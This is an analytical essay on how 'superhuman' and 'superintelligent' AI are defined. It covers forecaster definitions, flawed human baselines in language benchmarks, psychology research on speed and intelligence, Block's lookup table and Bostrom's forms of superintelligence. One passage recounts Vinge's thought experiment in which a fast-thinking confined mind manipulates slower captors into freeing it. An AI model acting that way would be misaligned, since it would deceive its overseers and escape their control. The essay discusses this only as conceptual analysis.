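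Other definitions compare machines with groups of people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do, which rules out AlphaFold and AlphaGo. This is much more demanding than Good's definition, because the machine must also beat people at work they can divide among themselves. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) likewise reserves the word for feats that no group of people could perform. The minimum it describes, however, is a large number of machines, each more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed, so part of their superiority comes from speed and numbers.

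AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, explicitly includes speed in its definition of a milestone called the "superhuman coder". Its *Timelines Forecast* defines this as a system that an AI company could run on 5% of its computing budget, in 30 times as many copies as the company has research engineers. Each copy has to finish coding tasks, on average, in a thirtieth of the time that the company's best engineer needs. This requirement applies to the time per task, so the copies don't have to think or type 30 times faster.

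A company with 100 research engineers would get 3,000 copies, each doing in a day what takes the company's best engineer six working weeks. If the work divided perfectly, the copies would equal 90,000 engineers as good as that one. They must also cover every researcher's area of expertise. The definition doesn't require any copy to write a program that the company's engineers could not write themselves, so the system counts as superhuman because of its speed, breadth and number of copies.

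The same group has since moved away from this. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) changed the main milestone to the "Automated Coder", which can replace a project's entire coding staff. Working alone on 5% of the project's computing power, it has to be as productive as the human coders would be without AI. The definition drops the factors of 30, so many slow copies could qualify. The group also relaxed its definition of a "superhuman AI researcher", which used to require the output the project's best researchers would have if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous, and now only requires matching their productivity. Despite the name, a system could qualify if it can do the coding and match the top human researcher's judgement about which experiments to run.

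The AI Futures Project is unusual in putting a number on the margin. For its "superintelligent AI researcher", the gap between the machine and the project's top human researcher must be twice the gap between the top researcher and the median one. With ability *s* in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people spread around the average, the condition is

*s*(machine) − *s*(top) = 2 × (*s*(top) − *s*(median)).

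If the median is 0 and the top researcher is one in a thousand, *s*(top) is about 3.1 and the machine needs an *s* of 9.3. On a normal distribution, about one person in 10^20 is that able, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. To give the number a meaning, the group imagines drawing researchers from parallel Earths. The formula makes "much better" precise, but nobody can calibrate it on real people.

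### With a time limit and without one

Most of these definitions leave out time, so two people can use the same one and mean different things. Under a *time-limited standard*, a machine is superhuman if it beats people who have the same amount of time. Under a *time-free standard*, it must do what people could not do with any realistic amount of time.

ENIAC's calculation of π passes the time-limited standard but fails the time-free one. In the time ENIAC took to calculate 2,037 digits, a person working at Euler's reported pace would have calculated about 170, assuming the work grows with the square of the number of digits. But that person would reach 2,037 digits in about five working years, and people have put far more labour than that into mathematical tables. The calculator and the machine that translates contracts also fail the time-free standard.

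A machine may pass the time-free standard through speed alone. By the same square rule, a person would need 2.5 billion hours, or more than a million working years, to compute a million digits of π, which an ordinary laptop can do. Other feats would pass for a better reason, which is that people simply lack the skill. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might have such skills, for example decoding thoughts from brain signals, and they count these as outperforming all humans.

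What counts as "realistic" also depends on whether the comparison is with one person or with humanity. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog proposed a human career as the cut-off. Someone who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on software engineering does ten years of it, so a machine that reliably completed longer tasks would be superhuman, and one that completed 200-year tasks would obviously be. This holds for a comparison with one person, but it holds for humanity only if the work is serial, because a hundred people who can share a 200-year task can complete it in two years.

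Neither standard suits every task. Driving and conversation have built-in deadlines, so a perfect response that comes a minute late is a failure. A mathematical proof is just as good if it takes a year. The time limit in a test of people often depends on what the researchers could afford rather than on the task, and the ranking of people and machines can change when both get more time.

### The people in the human baseline

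A *human baseline* is the score that people get on a test that machines also take. In the years before ChatGPT, programs began to beat the baselines on popular tests of language understanding, and researchers described the results as superhuman. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, went back to find out how the test makers had measured the people. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

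SuperGLUE was a set of ten such tasks, and the best programs beat the human score on six of them. On most of the tasks, people had answered only a small part of the test. The extreme case was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. People answered 100 questions, 3% of the test, and scored 89.0%, while the best program in the comparison scored 92.4% on the full test. With only 100 questions, the human score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the program's 3.4-point lead could easily be due to which questions the people happened to get.

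For the first version of SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the researchers advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes and paid them $9 an hour, which comes to 24 seconds and six cents a question. They calculated the human score by comparing one worker's answer with those of the others, so a worker who chose a different but reasonable phrase lost marks. The best programs beat the human score by 8.3 points. That may be a genuine lead over people who are hurrying, but it is little evidence of a lead over people who read carefully.

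Some of the answer keys were also wrong. One question in SuperGLUE asks what affects the motion of an object, and the key marks "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. Understanding the passage doesn't help a person answer this correctly, but a program can do better by learning the quirks of the data, because its training examples come from the same source. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a question-answering program whose accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

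Some flaws in the comparison favoured the humans. For BoolQ and five other tasks, the human score was the majority vote of five workers, all of whom had done at least as well as the median worker in a trial. Such a score is harder to beat than one typical worker's. On another task, the human score was the average of individuals' scores. The leaderboard reported results from several different reference groups in one row labelled "human", without distinguishing them.

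Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but that the evidence could not rule it out either. Their results for those systems are now out of date. ChatGPT, then new, scored below the human baseline on several of these tasks, and AI systems have improved greatly since. The criticism of the method still applies to any test that reports a human score without explaining how the people got it.

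### Whether a comparison can be fair

Better baselines would not put people and programs on equal terms. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a game between them can be uneven: what each side perceives, how it can act, how much it has practised, what knowledge others have compiled for it, how much computing power it has, whether fear or tiredness affects it, and how much knowledge it has of the world outside the game.

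DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, is an example of the first. It beat two professionals in private matches while seeing the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from every player. The developers then made it move a camera around the map as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. One match can't establish that the camera caused the loss, but it illustrates how a claim of victory can depend on a condition most spectators would not notice.

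Trying to remove every advantage leads to absurd results. Deep Blue used stored tables of openings and endgames and could simulate positions, so perhaps Kasparov should have had the same tables and spare boards for trying out moves. If people may use any aid the machine has, a player could eventually consult the program itself, and the same algorithm would choose the moves for both sides. If the organizers instead dismiss each of the machine's aids as mere calculation and remove it, nothing the machine does could count as mastery. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial system essentially equivalent to a human, with a human history of experience.

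This seems right, but few claims need complete fairness. For someone choosing who should translate a contract, the fact that a machine never gets tired is simply a reason to use it. Canaan and colleagues similarly point out that an advantage that looks unfair in a game may be very useful in real work. They do reject the inference that a machine has human-level intelligence because it wins a game. Narrower claims only need to state the conditions of the comparison, so that readers can decide whether those conditions match the situation they care about.

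### Human baselines in 2025 and 2026

Reporting standards have improved since Tedeschi and colleagues wrote in 2023. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, includes much of what they asked for. Developers should state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers who have no baseline should explain why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or infeasible.

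*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading models with the STREAM criteria and found noticeable differences. Reports across the industry were weak on examples of test questions and on the conditions testers used to elicit the models' performance. Because the three reports came out before the standard, they are better evidence of where developers started than of whether developers comply with it.

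Some test makers also use a more suitable reference group. GDPval compares models with experienced professionals rather than crowdworkers answering a question every 24 seconds. But *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels of Morris and colleagues, finds that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

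Cost is probably one reason. An answer to a SQuAD question cost six cents, while an expert who charges $100 an hour costs $700 for a seven-hour task, more than 11,000 times as much. Tests that are hard enough for current models therefore tend to base each human score on few people, the same problem that made the BoolQ result so uncertain.

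## Is speed part of intelligence?

Psychologists had to decide how much credit to give for a fast answer long before there were electronic machines to test. Their results suggest that, for people, thinking faster means being more intelligent mainly when the problems are easy.

### Level, range and speed

The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1927) complained that the intelligence tests of his day mixed three things. On the US Army's Alpha test, for example, one recruit could outscore another by doing harder tasks, more tasks of equal difficulty, or the same tasks faster, and nobody knew how much each contributed to the score. Thorndike proposed measuring them separately, as level, range and speed.

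Range can be counted and speed can be timed, so only level was difficult to measure. Thorndike called one task harder than another if fewer people could do it when nobody failed for lack of time. This condition matters because a time limit can make a long task look harder than it is. Anyone who can add two numbers can add a column of two hundred, but slow adders will fail if they have only five minutes. By this definition, a person's level doesn't depend on how fast they work.

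Thorndike thought all three were essential, since a mind that needed infinite time for each task would never produce anything. But he considered level "by far the most important", because nothing else can replace it. If the ablest person available can't do a task, nobody can, but other people can take over easier tasks that person does slowly. He pointed out that nobody asks how fast Milton could write doggerel. His argument depends on extra time no longer helping beyond some point, which his definition of difficulty requires.

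He conceded that giving speed a moderate weight does a test little harm, and may even improve the result for a given amount of testing time. Speed can therefore be a sign of intelligence that takes little time to measure, without being part of intelligence.

Psychologists now distinguish *speed tests* from *power tests*. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* gives the classical definition of a speed test as one with items so simple that anyone could solve them given enough time. People therefore differ only in how many items they finish. A power test has hard items and ample time, so people differ in which items they can solve.

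Suppose Anna answers an easy item in three seconds and Ben in six. Given ten hard puzzles, Anna can solve six, taking two minutes on each, and Ben can solve nine, taking ten minutes on each. Anna wins a one-minute speed test by 20 items to 10, and Ben wins the power test by nine puzzles to six. If the tester allows only half an hour for the puzzles, Anna wins those too, by six to three. A time limit can therefore turn a power test into something closer to a speed test, and a reader can't tell from the scores alone that this has happened.

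### How closely speed and intelligence go together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use the term "general intelligence" for what the tests have in common. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 172 studies with 53,542 participants, which found that people with higher general intelligence react faster. The paper describes the correlations as strong, but most correlations reported elsewhere are moderate at best.

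In one study of 1,176 young adults, general intelligence correlated at 0.25 with one speed test and at 0.43 with another, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. *Working memory and processing speed training in schizophrenia*, a trial protocol, gives 0.30 to 0.40 as the typical range for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* reports 0.17 to 0.36, and notes that even this may be too high because its intelligence tests had time limits.

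Speed accounts for about 6% of the variation in intelligence if the correlation between them is 0.25, and about 18% if it is 0.43. If both traits follow a normal distribution, the faster of two randomly chosen people is also the more intelligent one 58% of the time at the lower correlation and 64% at the higher, compared with 50% by chance.

*Binet's Error* describes an old explanation that compares people with computers, in which everyone runs the same mental program on an easy task and those with faster processors finish sooner. There would be a strong case for calling a faster machine more intelligent if processor speed also explained differences in intelligence generally, but correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained. Schirner and colleagues also note that training people to work faster doesn't improve their results on tests they haven't practised. Some of the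 correlation may come from things that affect both speed and intelligence, such as health. Reaction times lengthen with age, and they predict death better than high blood pressure or obesity does.

### Better solvers who take longer

The same 1,176 people took a power test, which has 24 visual patterns, each with a missing piece, in order of increasing difficulty and with no time limit. People who solved more of the puzzles tended to be slower, with a correlation of 0.72 between the number of right answers and the typical time for a right answer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fast processing made people good at such puzzles.

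Good solvers could be slower overall simply because they attempt harder puzzles, which take everyone longer. The test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so they get further. Schirner and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing times on each puzzle separately, and found that people with higher scores were faster on the first eight puzzles but slower on the remaining sixteen.

The comparison counts only right answers, and the puzzles are multiple-choice, so some of the weak solvers who got a hard puzzle right had presumably guessed. Guessing is quick, so the real difference on the hardest puzzles may be smaller than it looks. Speed on the two simple tests had almost no correlation with time on the puzzles (0.03 and −0.04), and guessing doesn't obviously explain that result. How quickly someone sorts cards apparently doesn't predict how long they will take over a hard problem.

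Schirner and colleagues then built computer models of 650 participants' brains and connected each one to a simulated decision-making circuit. The models of people with higher scores decided more slowly and made fewer mistakes. The researchers suggest that some brains collect evidence for longer before committing to an answer. A simulation can show only that this mechanism would work, but it makes the pattern easier to understand.

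Other studies have found similar results. In 2014, Frank Goldhammer and colleagues reported on data from the field trial of an international survey of adult skills. People who spent longer on a computer-based problem were more likely to solve it, especially if it was hard. They found the opposite for reading tasks, probably because fluent reading is largely automatic. *Automatic for the kids* reports that a later analysis of the survey's main data confirmed the result for problem solving. It also describes a study of 2,000 Finnish youths in which those who reasoned better spent more time on complex problems and performed better on them.

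The effects are not always large. In *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated*, more skilled readers spent longer on computer-based reading tasks, but the coefficient for skill was 0.09, compared with 0.39 for task difficulty. *Faster ≠ Smarter* found that more able children take longer to reach wrong answers, but it also describes its effects as modest.

These findings are compatible with the correlation between intelligence and reaction time if one separates the time per step from the number of steps. Someone who needs 20% less time for each step but takes twice as many steps will take 60% longer overall. On an easy item, extra steps aren't worth taking, so the person who needs less time per step finishes first.

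### Dennett's argument that speed is essential

A correlation between speed and intelligence can't show whether speed is part of intelligence or only tends to accompany it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) argued in *Fast Thinking* that speed is "of the essence" because the world keeps changing. A creature that can't work out the relevant changes in time to fend for itself is not practically intelligent, he argued, however complex its brain. He compared this to software for shooting down missiles, which nobody would call the right program if it ran a thousand times too slowly to hit one.

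Dennett asks the reader to imagine two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower than the other. The slow one might consist of beer cans tied together with string. In one sense they have the same capabilities, because they give the same output for every input. But only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. A decision that takes it one second takes the slow machine eleven and a half days, and a conversation that takes an hour with the fast machine would take 114 years with the slow one. Dennett thought we might reasonably say that the fast machine literally has a mind but refuse to say the same of the slow one.

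He did not think that anything special happens above a certain speed. Speed matters only relative to the environment. If everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

That concession supports an argument against him. By his account, the slow machine counts as a mind in a sufficiently slow universe but would stop counting as one if it were moved here, although nothing inside it would have changed. One could reasonably conclude that the move would change only how useful the machine is. A rock weighs less on the Moon than on Earth but has the same mass, and someone who thinks intelligence is more like mass than weight will say that the machine is equally intelligent in both universes but useless in ours.

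Dennett accepts part of this. He wrote that a program too slow for practical use could still reveal the essence of a mind, so its slowness would be a serious failure for an engineer but only an inconvenience for a scientist. He also mentions patients with a form of Parkinson's disease who may be demented or just terribly slowed down, and says the condition is crippling either way. That is true, but the difference still matters to a doctor deciding how to treat them or a relative wondering whether they understand what is said.

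The disagreement is partly over whether "intelligence" means coping with an environment or having a certain kind of mental organization. Dennett's argument works well for the first meaning and for tasks with built-in deadlines, such as driving, but it is much weaker for work that can wait, such as proving a theorem.

### Block's stored answers

Dennett's slow machine does the right processing, but too late. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the opposite case, a machine that answers promptly and correctly with hardly any processing. He was arguing against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can pass a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

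Block's machine works as follows.

1. A test lasts an hour and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite.
2. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's contributions are sensible. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. The team records these conversations on tape.
4. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

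The machine gives a sensible answer to whatever the judge types. Yet Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its answers is that of its programmers. By intelligence he meant being able to think or reason at all, not doing so better than someone else. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and so plays brilliant games without needing to understand chess.

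Block's argument was not about speed, but it affects how we should interpret speed comparisons. The machine takes only as long to answer as it needs to look something up. The programmers did the thinking years earlier, and the judge's timing leaves out their hours. The machine could therefore have a huge speed ratio without reasoning at all. Deep Blue's endgame tables were a small version of such a machine, since a program can play any position in them perfectly and at once without working anything out.

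The obvious reply is that the full table is impossible. Block considered an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which allows (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He suggested that a smaller vocabulary and a more economical table might help, but they wouldn't help enough. If the judge had only a thousand possible remarks at each of 50 turns, and the machine stored one reply to each, the table would still need about 10^150 entries.

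Block's main answer was that size doesn't matter to his argument, because he was attacking a definition and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. His critics could amend the definition to require that a machine answer without such an explosion in the number of cases. But he said this would concede his point, because intelligence would then depend on how a machine produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

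McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports Copeland and Proudfoot's response that Turing claimed only that a machine which did well in the test would in fact be thinking. Since he was not offering a definition, they say, a lookup table that can't exist is no objection to his claim. This seems right about the test as a practical tool.

McDermott's own, more radical objection supposes that scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up software by working out results in advance and storing them. In principle, they could automate this and repeat it step by step until the whole program became a table, without anyone having to invent Aunt Bertha's replies. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, it isn't obvious at which step the intelligence disappeared, so one can't just assume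 that the table lacks it. But Block could answer that the thinking took place while the computer was filling in the table, just as the human programmers did their thinking while filling in theirs.

McDermott also noticed that to pass for a person, the table must store how long Aunt Bertha would hesitate before each character. Otherwise, a judge could ask her for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203, and would know that she was a machine if both answers came back equally fast. Because the delays can be stored like everything else in the table, a slow answer is no better evidence of thought than a fast one.

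A quick, correct answer is weak evidence of intelligence if someone could have stored it beforehand, as with a chess endgame or a published exam. A machine that answers many kinds of new question can't be relying only on a table of answers, because no table is big enough, so it must do more with what it has stored than look up answers.

### Formal measures with and without time

Some researchers want a definition of intelligence that applies equally to people, animals and machines, and have tried to write one as a formula. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, claim to capture the concept "in the broadest reasonable sense", and they develop the measure at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent that acts in an environment, which could be anything from a simple game to a world, and receives observations and rewards in return. The agent's intelligence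 Υ is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

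Legg and Hutter's formula does not include time spent thinking. The environment waits for the agent's next action, whether that takes a microsecond or a century. Their measure has drawn criticism for other reasons. For example, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor (the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data) that motivates the formula's weights.

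There is a reasonable case for leaving time out of a measure of intelligence. If computing time is scarce, the shortage already lowers every real agent's results, so the measure needs no separate term for it. And if someone invented computers so powerful that time no longer mattered, it would be odd to call them unintelligent for using a lot of it. The first point holds only when the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks, and in Legg and Hutter's formula it doesn't.

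José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe published an alternative in 2010. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score, though a longer test gives a more reliable score. The test starts with simple environments and short periods, then gives the subject more time and adjusts the difficulty to how well the subject is doing. The score depends on rewards earned in physical time, so thinking for too long lowers it. Speed alone earns nothing, because Hernández-Orallo and Dowe balance the environments so that random actions earn zero reward on average.

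The two approaches can rank the same agents differently. Suppose a slow agent takes a day over each action and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while a fast agent acts once a second and earns 0.3 on average. Both already know the environment, and the scoring below is simplified.

| How the tester scores them | Slow genius | Fast mediocrity |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per action, no clock | 1 | 0.3 |
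| Average reward per action, stopping after one hour | 0 (no action yet) | 0.3 |
| Average reward per action, stopping after 100 days | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total reward over 100 days | 100 | about 2.6 million |

Legg and Hutter's measure corresponds to the first row, and ranks the genius higher no matter how slow it is. The anytime test is closer to the second and third rows. It favours the mediocrity if the tester stops early and the genius if the test runs long enough, just as Anna's and Ben's results depended on the time limit.

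The last row measures output, which may be what an employer cares about if many mediocre results are worth more than a few excellent ones. It is hard to accept as a measure of intelligence, because doubling the mediocre machine's clock speed would double its score without enabling it to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

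## Would a human mind run faster be superhuman?

A program that computes π gains only speed from faster hardware, because it has one skill. A human mind has many skills and can learn more, so it is a much better starting point for arguing that speed could produce superhuman intelligence. Nobody has built a faster human mind, so the evidence so far consists of thought experiments, whose conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

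### Weak and strong superhumanity

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished two ways a machine might surpass people, one of which is thinking faster. In discussing whether people could keep a highly intelligent machine locked up, he asked readers to imagine being confined at home, with little access to data, by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do two years of planning in 63 seconds of the captors' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom.

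Vinge called a human-level mind that runs faster *weak superhumanity*. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what *strong superhumanity* would be like, but argued that speed alone wouldn't produce it, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours. Vinge thought we might see something different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

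Vinge left the question open, but he clearly expected the answer to be no, and that seems right. A dog can't write down what it has worked out or learn algebra from a book, and living longer wouldn't change that. The example is a good objection to the idea that enough speed would make any mind superhuman. It doesn't show what would happen to a person, who already has language, writing and mathematics. Vinge also didn't think weak superhumanity was feeble, since the prisoner in his example escapes by fast thinking alone.

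### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms.

- *Speed superintelligence* is a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. "Much" means by several orders of magnitude.
- *Collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields.
- *Quality superintelligence* is a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking.

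Bostrom added the collective form later, having ruled out groups in 1998 because they are not intellects. Today's companies and universities still don't qualify, because the standard is far above anything that exists. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with present-day technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Newton's calibre, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such geniuses alive at once.

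Bostrom illustrates quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their heads than we do, yet they have no mathematics, so the difference must lie largely in how the human brain is organized. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

The simplest speed superintelligence would be a *whole brain emulation* running on fast hardware. This is a program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think as it does. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, according to a book passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). If a thesis takes five years, or about 43,800 hours, the emulation would need about 4.4 hours.

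| | 10,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Outside time for five years of study | 4.4 hours | 2.6 minutes |
| Thinking time in one outside week | 192 years | about 19,000 years |
| How long a one-second delay lasts for the mind | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| How long a three-week experiment lasts for the mind | 575 years | about 57,500 years |

The five years in the first row include nights and holidays. A mind that never rested could finish the degree in about 10,000 working hours, or one hour at the lower speed.

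Bostrom also describes a fast mind watching a friend's dropped teacup fall towards the carpet over several hours. That is a bit too long, since a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which at 10,000 times human speed would seem like a little over an hour.

The factor of a million comes from comparing components. For example, light travels over a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors switch over a million times faster than neurons fire. Bostrom uses these ratios to argue that physics permits such a speed-up. They can't be used to predict how fast an emulation would run, just as ENIAC's clock rate couldn't be used to predict how long it would take to compute π.

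### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms by what they could achieve. A system's *indirect reach* is everything it could eventually do, including by first building something more capable. The three forms have equal indirect reach because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. Humanity has the same indirect reach if people can eventually build any of the three. Indirect reach is therefore useless for deciding what is superhuman, because it would put us in the same class as our most capable possible successors.

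The forms of superintelligence differ in their *direct reach*, meaning what a system can do as it is. Speed is best for long chains of steps in which each depends on the last, and numbers are best for work that people can divide or that needs many perspectives. Bostrom thinks quality superintelligence would "in some vague sense" be the most capable, because it could solve problems that are in practice beyond the other two forms.

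Suppose a million people think for a week, and one person thinks for a week at a million times normal speed. Both do about 19,000 years of thinking. The million people can each search a different archive, but they can't work through a proof with a million consecutive steps any sooner than one of them could. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* suggest that the fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do at least as well, because it can do the separate pieces one after another and has nobody to coordinate. The notes give one possible exception, which is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but add that one fast system could also vary its approach over time. Some systems could, but a person who spends a thousand years on a problem may keep making the same mistake.

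Speed gives a mind less of an advantage over humanity as a whole than over one person. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a person, around the clock, works as many hours as 42,000 full-time researchers. At a million times, it works as many hours as about four million, which is probably fewer than the world employs. One very fast mind would outperform any individual at almost any kind of thinking, but its advantage over the whole research community would mainly be in work that can't be divided among many people.

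### The argument in premises

The case for calling a faster human mind superhumanly intelligent rests on four premises.

1. The mind has every ability that a human has.
2. Thinking time limits many human achievements.
3. The extra time stays productive.
4. The outside world does not hold the mind back.

The conclusion is that the mind would outperform people in practically every field.

If the original person is capable enough, the argument works well for fields that consist mostly of thinking, such as mathematics, and less well the more a field depends on other people or on physical processes. Even if all four premises are true, the argument has a gap, because the second premise is about *many* achievements and the conclusion is about *practically every* field.

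Speed can close part of the gap. It could improve even social skill, although a conversation goes at a fixed pace. At 10,000 times human speed, a two-second pause gives five and a half hours to think. A negotiator with that long to prepare each sentence, and the other side's published statements at hand, would rarely say anything careless. Bostrom's example of Marcel Proust is a harder case. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hacks could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, the work of one solitary genius. He was writing about the number of writers, not their speed, but it is also unclear whether a single hack could do it in a thousand years.

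### Starting from a complete human mind

The first premise is true of an accurate emulation by definition, so it is easy to overlook, but the argument depends on it more than on any other premise. The mind already has all the abilities described in the conclusion, and speed only lets it use them more.

It also matters whose mind is run faster, because no single person has every human ability. People with congenital amusia, for example, can't recognize a simple tune, though they are normal in most other ways. Bostrom uses the condition to show that some talents need specialized circuitry on top of general processing power. An emulation of someone with amusia would still be unable to recognize tunes if it ran 10,000 times faster. An emulation of an average adult would start far behind the best specialists in every field and would have to learn to surpass them.

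A human mind run faster could probably learn a great deal. At 10,000 times human speed, twelve doctorates of five years each would take about 53 hours. This depends on the person's existing ability to study an unfamiliar subject and become competent in it. A chess program lacks that ability, so running it a million times faster would bring it no closer to holding a conversation.

An AI system that does some human work quickly may have far more abilities than a chess program and still lack some that any adult has. Speeding it up does not supply the missing ones. Anyone applying the argument to such a system has to show first that it can do everything a person can do or learn to do, and its speed is no evidence of that. Bostrom allows for trivial exceptions. In a note to the book, he writes that a very fast system that could do everything except dance a mazurka should still count, because the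 abilities that matter are those with economic or strategic importance. A system that couldn't notice its own mistakes or learn from last month's work would have a more serious gap.

### Whether the extra time stays productive

Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". He didn't explain why, but three weeks at a million times human speed is over 57,000 years of thought. Later in the essay, he wrote that a mind whose capacity stays the same would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. At the same speed, that would happen much sooner than a few weeks, since three thousand years of thought would take 26 hours.

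Bostrom worries that a human-like mind might go mad or fall into a rut, even with holidays and a variety of tasks. He also worries that if its memory is finite, it will eventually have to forget one thing for each new thing it learns.

The mind's operators could replace it before it wears out. They could save a copy at the start, run it for a 40-year career, and then start a fresh copy that reads the previous one's notes. At a million times human speed, each career takes 21 minutes, so nearly 480 fit in a week. If every copy spends its first ten years catching up, three-quarters of the time is left for new work. Human scholarship gets past the limits of a single lifetime in much the same way. But passing on notes doesn't help with an idea that one person has to hold in mind all at once.

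Isolation could also waste the extra time. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines a sealed room from the cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, in which a year passes for two people during one day outside, and finds few important uses for it. A researcher in the room can't send the one email that would finish a project, and a hard drive may fail. Nobody points out a small but fatal error, or mentions that another field solved the problem long ago. The occupants also age a year for each day outside, so a person who used the room to earn a dozen doctorates would spend the best decades of their life there.

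Most of this doesn't apply to an emulation. It doesn't age, and it can use the internet and the outside world's power stations and chip factories. While it waits for one answer, it can work on something else, or slow down to normal speed if it has nothing else to do. The essay suggests that people who see little value in fast minds are implicitly picturing someone stuck in the sealed room.

That reply is good at the room's speed-up of 365, where a web page that loads in one second seems to take six minutes, but it weakens as the speed rises. At a million times human speed, the same page takes over eleven days, and a colleague who takes an hour to answer keeps the mind waiting for 114 years. A very fast mind is therefore almost as cut off as one in the sealed room. It can slow down to talk to people, but it loses its speed advantage while it does.

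Additional thinking may also produce fewer discoveries as the easy ones run out. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader counted significant advances in four published lists and reported that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much. If so, a thousand times as much scientific labour produced no more major discoveries. This is weak evidence, because the figures come from one commenter and depend on how the lists' compilers defined "significant".

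He blamed the way science is organized. Scientists can't read most of what others write, so good work goes unnoticed. A physicist in the same discussion said the problems themselves had become harder. Early experiments on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) were fairly simple, but some years later a publishable one needed several layers stacked almost perfectly, with wires in exact positions. A single fast mind could escape the organizational problem, since it would have time to read everything. If discoveries just keep getting harder, it would face the same difficulty as everyone else and make them sooner, though by less than we would expect from its speed ratio.

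### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the belief that one only has to think about a problem smartly enough to solve it, which he called "thinkism". He objected to a scenario in which a machine smarter than people works out how proteins fold within hours, orders some by email, and has working nanotechnology two days later. Kelly thought this scenario confused intelligence with work.

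His counterexamples are ageing, nuclear fusion and particle physics. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Getting the data takes experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the processes they model, but someone has to test them against those processes at their normal speed.

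He is right that the fourth premise is false as stated. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a person would experience a three-week laboratory test as 575 years.

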